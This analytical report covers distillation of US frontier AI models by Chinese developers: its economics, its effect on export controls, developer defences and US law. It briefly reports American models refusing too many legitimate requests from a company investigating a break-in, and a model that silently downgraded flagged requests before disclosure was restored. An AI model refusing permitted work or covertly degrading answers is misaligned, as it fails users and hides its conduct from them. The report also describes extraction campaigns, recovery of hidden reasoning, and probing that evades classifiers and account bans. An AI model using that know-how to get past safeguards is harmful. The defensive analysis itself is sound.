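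Followers have won a large share of usage but a much smaller share of the money. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 64% of traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Total traffic grew so fast that their volume still rose nearly fortyfold, by Taboga's estimate. On Vercel, a similar platform, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Neither platform is typical of the whole market. Epoch AI, for example, notes that most Claude users probably don't use it through OpenRouter.

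There is no sign yet that free-riding has discouraged investment. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of sales at its pace in the first half of 2026. But competitive pressure can also drive heavy spending. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that leaders have to put every dollar into the next training run, because the others catch up when growth slows. Investors might also have spent more if nobody could copy the results.

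According to the prospectus, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which may explain why the damage has been limited. The invented example probably exaggerates what a follower six to nine months behind can take, because it assumes that a model earns only half its income in its first six months. Anthropic's reliance on recent models also means that it must keep paying for new ones to hold on to its customers.

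Opinions differ about the longer term. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told Fortune that the Alibaba accusation might make Anthropic look strategically important, but that doubts about its future profits would probably matter more. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook thought that copying might instead prove Claude's value, and compared Claude's customers to people who pay more for a new car than a used one (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

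Share-price movements around Kimi K3's release suggest that a strong follower hurts other followers first. Zhipu's shares fell by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and 5%. Taboga attributes the difference to the American companies also selling finished products, reliability and contracts that a business can enforce, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax compete mainly on the model itself. This is weak evidence because other news was moving markets on the same days.

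### What customers and leaders gain from followers

In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) built a mathematical model of a leader and a copier. The copier buys answers from the leader at the leader's price, and each additional answer improves its quality by less than the one before. Customers differ in how much they care about quality. Each buys whichever model offers the most value after subtracting its price, or buys neither.

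In one of their settings, the leader's model has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.60, and the copy has a quality of 0.5 and a price of 0.15. A customer who gives quality a weight $s$, between 0 and 1, gets a net benefit of $s - 0.60$ from the leader's model and $0.5s - 0.15$ from the copy. Without the copy, the 40% of customers with $s$ above 0.6 buy from the leader. With the copy available, only those above 0.9 do. The 60% between 0.3 and 0.9 buy the copy, and half of them had previously bought nothing. The leader's sales revenue falls by three-quarters, and customers' total net benefit rises by 56%.

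Customers do gain, but Sen and colleagues hold the leader's quality fixed. Their analysis therefore leaves out the main harm in the free-rider argument, that the leader may build a worse model next time. The leader also keeps its price at 0.60 in this setting, although a real company would probably cut it.

Epoch AI points out that leaders also benefit from followers, whose published methods they can copy. DeepSeek, for example, published GRPO, the RL algorithm behind R1. Competition from open-weight models also seems to have encouraged American companies to release their own, and Taboga lists families from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Customers save money too. The start-up Lindy reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

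Extraction accounts for only part of these benefits and of the leaders' losses. For example, if Chinese developers would have published similar models six months later without it, extraction gave customers those models six months sooner.

### What leaders can do, and who bears the cost

The surest way for a leading developer to prevent extraction is to keep its best model off the market or sell it only to selected customers. Epoch AI considers such restrictions a serious limit on distillation. However, other customers then get only weaker models, and the developer loses sales to any competitor that doesn't restrict access. Outside researchers without access also can't test the model. Toner told the Senate that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She recommended that they disclose what their models can do and how far AI is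 automating their own research.

A company could also stop selling API access and offer the model only in its own applications. Interconnects predicts that some companies may do this, but that no leading developer will risk it soon. Software companies that build on the API would lose a supplier, and researchers who run thousands of automated tests would find their work much harder.

Restricting who may buy means checking customers more strictly, and Toner warns that such measures are likely to block legitimate users by mistake. Restrictions can also cut off people they don't target. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a security concern rather than distillation. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

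Five senators warned in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that customers who fear such interruptions may turn to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though other news may have contributed. They also described a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because American models refused too many of its requests. Cloud companies also have mixed incentives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to leading American models but also offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

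Releasing later delays copying but doesn't prevent it. If a follower needs six months after a release to copy the model, a three-month delay holds the follower back by three months. But customers also wait, and the leader loses three months of sales, perhaps to another American company that released on time.

The remaining option is to accept some copying and try to profit from it. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital proposes a legal, paid way to learn from American models except the newest, combined with continued efforts to make covert extraction more expensive. Those efforts would be necessary because a developer that can cheaply query the newest model under a false name has little reason to pay for an older one. Researchers and smaller companies that want to follow the rules would gain most.

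Alternatively, a leader can compete with the copy by selling a small model of its own. In the example from Sen and colleagues, a leader that matches the copy's quality and price wins back the copier's customers. Its revenue recovers from 25% of the original level to about 58%, after subtracting the cost of releasing the new model, and customers keep the low price. A large enough fine would also stop the copying if the leader could detect it reliably, but the leader could then keep charging a monopoly price.

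### Whether extraction weakens chip controls or makes them matter more

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China to limit Chinese developers' computing power. These rules do not cover a model's answers. Osmonbekov quotes Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official: "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model."

Anthropic has argued both that extraction undermines chip controls and that it strengthens the case for them. In its February disclosure, it wrote that extraction lets Chinese developers close the gap that the controls are meant to preserve, which leads people to conclude wrongly that clever engineering has beaten the controls. Just Security likewise argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. But Anthropic added that extraction at scale needs advanced chips, so restricting chips limits extraction too.

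Collecting the answers takes very few chips, because the American company's computers generate them. CNAS concludes that this frees Chinese developers' own computing power for other uses, and Interconnects calls distillation a "shortcut to more compute". The direct saving is small, though. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected would cost about $2.5 million at list price. At $2 an hour, that would rent 1.25 million hours of chip time, less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. Even that overstates the saving, because the list price includes Anthropic's profit.

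The larger benefit is that good examples let a developer get more out of its own chips. The formula that converts computing power into months gives a lag of $3.25 \log_2(R/m)$, where $R$ is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and $m$ is the factor by which distillation multiplies effective Chinese compute. With $R = 16$ and $m = 4$, the lag is 6.5 months. If tighter controls doubled $R$ to 32, the lag would rise by 3.25 months to 9.75, the same increase as if nobody distilled. So extraction can cancel part of what the controls have achieved without making further controls any less effective.

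That result assumes $m$ stays the same when chips become scarcer. If developers get more out of extraction and $m$ rises to 6, the lag reaches only 7.8 months. If they lack the chips to use what they extract and $m$ falls to 3, the lag reaches 11.1 months. The Apple study of distillation supports the first possibility, because it found that a teacher helps most when the student's developer has little compute, but it did not cover RL.

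Recent events lend more support to the view that chips are still the tighter limit. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. It also expects the time between its major models to double if it loses access to overseas computing. CNAS considers extraction a serious threat but still wants to keep chip controls, because they limit how much Chinese developers can absorb and deploy. Interconnects argues that restricting chip sales would achieve far more than trying to stop distillation, which it says is almost impossible to prevent completely.

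The history of the American lead over China in AI doesn't fit a simple story of extraction defeating export controls. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US technology-policy organisation SCSP, shows the lead on Epoch AI's index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the extraction campaigns were allegedly under way. US agencies date the extraction only to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe. However, earlier extraction may have gone unnoticed, and the lead was down to 5 points in a later comparison of Fable 5 with Kimi K3. SCSP also cautions that the narrowing doesn't establish its cause.

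Chip supply may matter more in future. According to The Decoder, Anthropic estimates in a policy paper that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the overall gap in compute widens that quickly, extraction would have to become much more valuable each year to keep Chinese developers from falling further behind. But Chinese developers also smuggle in chips and rent others abroad. Open-weight models further limit the reach of export controls, because foreign customers can run them on their own chips.

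### How much room a leader has to slow down

A company with a long lead can use some of that time for safety work, such as longer testing, and still release first. If Chhabra's figures are right, extraction has cut American companies' lead over Chinese ones to about half of what it would otherwise be. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may improve its models more slowly than competitors with looser safety measures.

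The competitors closest behind a leading American company, however, are usually American. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities. The company then released Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Stopping all Chinese copying would give Anthropic no extra time against OpenAI, though it might make it easier for American companies to agree to slow down together.

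During such a slowdown, a Chinese developer could use extraction to catch up with the American models it can query, but extraction could do little to take it further. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes copying, which mainly helps a developer catch up, from inventing new methods, which gives it a chance to overtake. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the less likely Chinese developers are to move ahead while American companies wait. People who think Chinese developers innovate well on their own therefore have more reason to worry that the United States would lose its lead in a pause.

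Copying can also be used to argue for faster AI development. CNAS warns that time to act is running out because AI systems may soon speed up AI research, so each generation that Chinese developers copy could help them build the next. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must defend their lead in computing power or risk an AI era shaped by authoritarian governments. Someone who accepts this may see a shorter lead as a reason to hurry. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they commit to new restrictions.

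The blogger ignacyr, by contrast, expects that companies may spend more time building safeguards before a release, because releasing early gives competitors a model to train on. There was little sign of this in the response to Kimi K3. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on a leading index, and Google also released new models. Taboga mentions speculation that American companies hold finished models in reserve to answer rivals' releases, but found no public evidence of it.

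## Whether developers can prevent it

Anyone who can buy a model's answers can store them, so a developer can't fully prevent distillation while it sells access. It can withhold the most useful material, block suspicious requests and make bulk collection expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI took all three steps in the second half of 2026, and both reported that far less hidden reasoning was being extracted. Neither has shown that these steps stop competitors from collecting enough text to train on.

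### Protecting the reasoning

A developer that hides its model's reasoning traces, or shows only summaries, leaves a distiller with the final answers and the model's visible actions. This also hurts honest customers, who can't see where the model went wrong. It offers less protection in coding tasks, where the model's commands, edits and test results remain visible and show a good part of the method.

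OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment on how much seeing a model's hidden reasoning helps in training another model on its work. The company trained copies of one pretrained model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive security. One copy was trained on the exact reasoning traces, and the other on what a customer sees: answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. The copy trained on the exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After further training with reinforcement learning (RL), it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested. With less, the other copy did better.

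OpenAI takes this as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of hacking ability. But much of the advantage from exact traces disappeared after RL, which gives the sceptics some of the evidence they lacked. The experiment also suggests that the text customers can see is good training material. Both students learned from the stronger model, so the comparison doesn't measure how much either gained over a student with no teacher.

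Hiding the reasoning is harder than it sounds, because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. The API therefore sends the reasoning to the customer in an encrypted form that the customer can't read, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that the company added to this exchange. When encrypted reasoning comes back, the API returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before it have changed since Claude produced it. The customer can choose to have the reasoning removed instead, and Claude continues without it. On its newest models, Anthropic also lets only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, reuse it, which makes a transcript taken from one account less useful on another.

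Honest developers often edit earlier parts of a conversation, for example by shortening old messages to save space, inserting reminders or changing the available tools halfway through a task. They now have to rewrite the software that does this, using replacement functions that Anthropic supplies. Removing the reasoning instead can significantly increase the output tokens they pay for. Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created from 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and extended it to every account with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

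OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed it. Both companies also prevent older models with weaker protections from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

A little outside evidence suggests that such repairs work. Independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July 2026 and reported the weakness. They later could not repeat the attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. This shows that the companies closed one gap, but others may remain.

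### Classifiers that recognise extraction

A classifier is a separate model that estimates how likely a request is to be an extraction attempt. The company blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. A low threshold catches more distillers but also blocks more honest users, especially those with good reasons to ask a model how it reached an answer. OpenAI tries to limit this problem by training its models to withhold their private reasoning but still explain a solution when a user asks. It also runs classifiers on the model's output, including anything the model passes to other software.

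OpenAI tested its new defences with automated attackers that were built on six different models and adapted to the system's responses. It reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

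At the first pair of rates, a distiller would need about 500 attempts to get each trace, instead of two. DeepSeek used about 600,000 reasoning examples for its small R1 models. Collecting that many would take 300 million attempts, compared with 1.1 million before.

Real distillers, though, would look for the technique that works best and repeat it rather than settle for the average. Anthropic describes a developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests to find which approaches got through. Nearly all failed, but the developer then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked. OpenAI's adaptive attackers imitate this search to some extent, but a company trying to finish a model may search for longer.

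Google has reported less. It said in February that it had protected Gemini's reasoning during the one large campaign it described, but it gave no success rate.

### What the 90 to 99% covers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most quoted result. On 12 October, the company announced early evidence that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as quoted in The Straits Times. Anthropic credits the combination of the limits on moving reasoning around, a new two-stage classifier, and faster action against networks of accounts, but has not said how much each contributed.

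Anthropic measured this fall on its own platform, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that there has been no independent audit. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If distillers took 110 units of reasoning before the change and 20 afterwards, but Anthropic noticed only 100 and 5 of them respectively, it would measure a 95% fall when the real one was 82%.

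The figure also covers only reasoning. Distillers can still collect final answers and code, have Claude grade their own model's attempts, or switch to another company's models. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by the proportions in Anthropic's range, between 1.5 and 15 million would have remained. Even the lower number is nearly twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small models.

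Still, a tenfold cut matters to a developer that needs fresh examples for each new skill. But Anthropic concedes that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system, and according to Hindustan Times, it has warned that the measures may not stay effective.

### What 0.1% means for honest users

Anthropic says its classifier has a false-positive rate of less than 0.1%, which presumably means it blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. At that rate, a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day would mistakenly block up to 10,000 of them.

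For people who use Claude as an agent, the rate per task matters more than the rate per request. A coding agent may send 200 requests in one session. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, 18% of such sessions would have at least one mistaken block. In practice, mistakes probably cluster, so most customers would never be blocked by mistake, while a researcher who studies how models reason might be blocked every day.

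The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on how common extraction attempts are. The table assumes 100 million requests, a classifier that catches 95% of extraction attempts, and a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%.

| Extraction attempts | Extraction attempts blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 99,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 99,900 | 51% |
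| 10,000 | 9,500 | 99,990 | 91% |

If the defences work and distillers leave, most of the people the classifier stops will be honest customers, who may also have to pay for their blocked requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, but only when the filter has an error rate it puts below 0.1%. Anthropic was more generous in June, when its billing guide for Fable 5 offered blocked customers a credit that made it cheaper to send the same request to another Claude model.

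The charge could make repeated probing expensive, as intended. At OpenAI's 0.2% success rate and a hypothetical charge of two cents per blocked request, 600,000 traces would cost about $6 million, slightly more than DeepSeek's published figure for V3's final training run. With a technique that worked half the time, a distiller would pay only about $12,000, so the charge's effect depends on how reliably the classifier blocks these requests.

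### Finding accounts that act together

Large campaigns spread their requests so thinly that no account looks unusual. On 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with a pattern typical of extraction from more than 4,000 users, or about four requests each. Investigators then found related patterns across more than 15,000 users and stopped the activity by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether a single organisation was behind all of the activity.

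Companies connect such accounts by comparing the wording and timing of requests, payment methods and other details. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, new accounts that start at the maximum rate, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large company. A university group that buys a subscription for one week of experiments could easily match this description.

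Anthropic prefers to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together, rather than ban them one at a time. It sometimes does this within two hours of an operation starting. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 70 per account every two hours. At that rate, a distiller who lost every account after two hours would need about 14,000 accounts to collect a million exchanges.

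That is an obstacle, but networks of this size exist. OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, and the pace increased over the summer. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

Identity checks are meant to make replacement accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require proof of identity when an account shows signs of reselling Claude or of operating from a country such as China, Russia or Iran, and can ban holders who don't provide it. It also caps usage by persistent abusers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The checks are hardest on honest people who travel, lack suitable documents or have reason not to give an American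 company their identity.

### Sharing warnings between companies

When one company prevents extraction, the people attempting it can move to another company's models. Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to models with safeguards it considered weaker, and Moonshot reportedly moved on to Google's and Meta's models. The US agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers of API access to compare what they see. OpenAI already passes technical signs of extraction to other developers. It shared its findings about the July campaign with the government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

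Sharing information about suspected customers has drawbacks. If one company wrongly flags a customer, every other provider may also suspect that customer, who would have no obvious place to appeal. Antitrust law also limits how closely competitors may cooperate.

Cloud platforms need the same protections, because customers can reach many models through them. Anthropic's check on edited conversations covers accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In its account of the July campaign, OpenAI still listed equal protection for models hosted by partners as a next step.

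### Altering the answers

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Blocking distillers would alert them that they have been caught, so companies would instead give them slightly worse answers, which degrade the distillers' model if it is trained on enough of them.

Anthropic had tried something similar three months earlier, and withdrew it within days. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would silently downgrade some requests. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes these as requests about advanced AI development, while WinBuzzer (2026) describes them as suspected distillation. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their tests of the model. Anthropic apologised and began sending flagged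 requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling users when it did so.

In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. Hidden safeguards can be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to choose a hidden safeguard and that users should know which safeguards apply to them.

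Its reversal seems right for any classifier that makes mistakes. Someone who gets an error message can complain or go elsewhere, but someone who gets subtly wrong code may use it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a service with 10 million honest requests a day could send out up to 10,000 deliberately worsened answers daily without the recipients knowing. The agencies write that Chinese developers run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Ordinary customers don't, so they might bear most of the harm.

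### Academic methods: text that teaches badly

Researchers have looked for a way to publish useful reasoning that makes poor training material. Savani and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The developer takes a small model of its own as a stand-in for the unknown student. Let $\ell$ be the stand-in's error on a set of test problems, and $p(y)$ the probability it gives to a possible next token $y$. Training on $y$ moves the stand-in's parameters in the direction that raises $\log p(y)$, so a small step changes the error in proportion to

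$$\Delta(y) = \nabla \ell \cdot \nabla \log p(y)$$

A positive value means that learning this token makes the student worse. The teacher, which would normally choose $y$ with probability $q(y)$, now chooses it with a probability proportional to

$$q(y) \, e^{\lambda \Delta(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher gives 0.50 to one token, 0.45 to another that is nearly as good, and 0.05 to a bad one. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 1 for the second token and 0 for the others, the probabilities become 0.28, 0.69 and 0.03. The text still makes sense, but the teacher now prefers the token that harms a student.

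In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on such text did much worse than students trained on ordinary text from a teacher of similar accuracy. However, a larger $\lambda$ also pushes the teacher towards worse tokens. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) argues that the best existing methods of this kind damage the teacher too much to be practical. The real student may also differ from the stand-in.

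The same paper proposes letting the teacher reason normally and then having a language model rewrite the trace, keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. A simple written instruction to the rewriting model was enough to make the traces much less useful for training, and the teacher's performance stayed the same or improved. The method might let companies show more reasoning than they do now. But it would also make the traces less useful to academic researchers, and a rewritten trace is a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

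### Academic methods: proving that copying took place

A watermark doesn't prevent distillation, but may prove it later. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists at each position, and the model slightly favours one of them. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of the text picks up the preference. The owner can then count how many of the student's tokens come from the favoured lists. If the lists each cover half the vocabulary and $g$ of $n$ tokens are on the favoured one, the test statistic is

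$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are on the favoured lists, $z$ is 4. An unrelated model would score that high by chance about once in 30,000 tests, assuming the tokens are independent.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected a teacher's watermark with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text carried it. The paper on trace rewriting objects that most such schemes raise false alarms often enough for an accused developer to deny the accusation. It reports that the watermark in its own rewritten traces could be detected very reliably, with essentially no false alarms. But even a perfect watermark has to be in place before the extraction, and it provides proof only after the student exists. By then the student's developer may have released the weights, which nobody can recall.

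Other tests need no watermark. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from a list of candidates. Shared phrases were unreliable evidence, but students copied their teachers' preferred sentence patterns, measured as sequences of parts of speech. The method works only if the true teacher is on the list. Like the finding that Kimi K3 often called itself Claude, a match can support an accusation but can't show how the developer got the text.

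### The market in resold access

The case that prevention must fail rests on the size of the market that distillers draw on. Zilan Qian described this market for ChinaTalk, and Uren built on that account in Lawfare. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a supply chain has developed to provide it. Some businesses supply accounts, others handle payment or identity checks, and proxies known as "transfer stations" pass the requests on. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Uren regards distillation as an offshoot of a trade that would exist without it.

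Chinese customers can buy Claude through resellers for 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers manage this partly by collecting free credits for new accounts and splitting one subscription among several people. Some charge for a leading model but supply a cheaper one. Some also sell AI developers logs of their customers' requests and Claude's replies.

Logs are a serious problem for every defence that looks for suspicious behaviour, because the requests come from people doing real work and there is no reason for a classifier to block them. Uren concludes that American measures would have at most a limited effect because the trade is so lucrative, and that the market would adjust to anything short of an outright ban on access.

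Uren wrote in July, before most of the new defences, which weaken part of this argument. Logs of the newest Claude models contain summaries and encrypted reasoning rather than readable traces, and only the original account can use the encrypted part, so the logs are less valuable. But each log still contains Claude's actions, the result and a realistic task, and Lambert considers realistic tasks the hardest part of a training set to obtain. OpenAI's experiment also suggests that visible text can be nearly as useful as exact traces, or more useful, once the student model has gone through RL.

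Anthropic also seems to have disrupted the resale trade. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue. That is about $840 million to $1.2 billion a quarter, based on its sales in the third quarter of 2026. The distillers it has identified can't have been paying that much. Even if each of the 190 million exchanges in its September disclosure contained 25,000 tokens, all charged at $25 per million, the total would be about $120 million. Most of the lost revenue must therefore come from other customers. Resold access is the most likely source, though some may have come from honest customers who left.

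It is less certain that the resellers will stay away. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. The case shows how persistent such businesses are, but it predates the new measures, so they may fare differently now.

Resale prices would be a useful test, and outsiders could track them without Anthropic's help. If bans, caps and charges make access expensive to supply, discounts should shrink. If genuine access to the newest Claude models still sells for 70 to 90% below the official price in spring 2027, the networks are probably replacing accounts as cheaply as before. Researchers would have to check that they were getting Claude, since resellers can also keep prices low by supplying something else.

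## Whether it breaks the law

No US statute specifically forbids training one model on another's answers. Whether a distiller has broken the law depends mostly on how it obtained the answers. Variant's *License to Distill*, the most detailed analysis of the possible claims, separates gaining access to a model from training on its answers, and finds the law much stricter about access. Variant is an investment firm and admits that it wants challengers to be able to distil. But Sokhansanj, who writes about policy rather than investments, also concludes that distillers most clearly break the law when they use unlawful means to get around a developer's safeguards.

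### What the terms of service forbid, and whom they bind

Anthropic's terms bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Anthropic also requires accurate account details and forbids customers to share credentials, resell the service or bypass its protections. OpenAI's commercial terms prohibit using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, according to Playtech's Romanian article *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema*. Google's terms for the Gemini API contain a similar ban.

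These terms bind the people who accept them. Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US courts generally enforce terms that a customer has to click to accept, but often don't enforce terms that merely appear on a website. Claude's users must accept the terms to create an account, so Anthropic should have little trouble proving a contract with the account holder.

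However, the account holder may not be the developer. A developer that buys logs of Claude's answers from a reseller has no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic could sue the reseller for breach of contract, but to hold the buyer liable, it would probably have to show that the buyer and reseller acted together. That would be easier to show for MiniMax, which allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company.

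Damages would also be hard to prove, because a contract claim normally compensates only for losses that the breach caused. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 for shared subscriptions and uses them to collect text that would have cost $2.5 million through the API. Anthropic could claim the $2 million difference as a loss caused by the improper access. The sales it later loses to the finished model might be far larger, but it would have to show how many customers left because of the copied text rather than the developer's own work, and even researchers haven't managed to separate those two effects.

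### Why the terms may be weaker than they look

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts would enforce the ban on training competing models. Their main argument is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Copyright is federal law and contract is state law, so a company that doesn't own the copyright in a text may not be able to use a contract to claim much the same control over copying.

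They compare distillation with a case between Google and Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, but its terms forbade copying them, and it accused Google of taking them through another company. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law displaced the contract claim. In 2024, a judge in California similarly rejected claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. The judge wrote that X was trying to create a private copyright system through terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

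AI companies are in a similar position, because they disclaim the copyright in their models' answers, or assign it to customers, and then restrict what customers do with those answers. Henderson and Lemley add that if these restrictions were enforceable, a distiller could never argue fair use, the exception to copyright that AI companies rely on when they train on other people's writing.

There are good replies to this argument. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another appeals court held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the two parties, and many courts still follow that decision. A more recent ruling against Anthropic also helps the AI companies. Reddit had sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, and Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. In March 2026 the federal court disagreed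 and sent the case back to a state court. Anthropic may still argue that its own terms survive preemption, but a distiller would cite Anthropic's earlier position against it.

Preemption is also a much weaker defence against the access rules, because a rule against false names is about honesty rather than copying. But a company that sues over access has to show a loss from the access itself. X failed to show one against Bright Data because the only harm it described came from copying and selling the posts. A developer with a choice of claims would therefore do better to sue over the false accounts and keep careful records of what they cost it.

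Unenforceable terms can still deter people who can't afford to test them in court, including academic researchers. Newman and Sawicki's *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) proposes penalising companies that accumulate such terms, as well as voiding the problematic ones.

### Copyright in text that nobody wrote

A copyright claim needs a protected work, and a model's answers usually aren't one. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the case did not settle how much a person must contribute. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it, although Tiwari (2026) writes in *Learning or Extraction?* that this cemented the ruling.

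The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt generally doesn't make someone the author of the output. It also rejected the argument that the law had to change to counter foreign competition such as distillation, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. If a user did contribute enough to be an author, the copyright would belong to the user rather than to the AI company. Anthropic assigns its rights in Claude's answers only to customers who comply with its terms, so it could argue that a distiller never received them, but this would matter only if Anthropic had rights to assign.

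Copyright in Claude's weights would not prevent distillation, because a distiller never sees or copies them. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that copyright covers numbers set by an automated process. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act doesn't help either. It forbids breaking digital locks only on copyrighted works, and encrypting a model's reasoning does not make it one.

In September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided that ROSS Intelligence, a defunct start-up, had not made fair use of Westlaw's summaries of court decisions when it trained a competing legal search tool on them. The ruling seemed to help the accusers, because the facts resemble distillation in that ROSS trained its product on a competitor's material.

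But people wrote Westlaw's summaries, so there was a copyright to infringe. Fair use is a defence to infringement, and a distiller doesn't need it if the text has no copyright. The ruling is therefore little help to a company whose model wrote the answers. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative-AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect parties to pending lawsuits to test its reasoning almost immediately. Anthropic has reason to want the ruling read narrowly, because it relies on fair use when authors sue it.

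Even if a court found a copyright in a model's answers, a distiller could cite older cases on reverse engineering. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, in which courts allowed companies to copy software to work out how it functioned. Connectix used what it learned to sell a program that competed with Sony's PlayStation. A distiller studies a model's behaviour without copying its code, though it does copy a great many answers.

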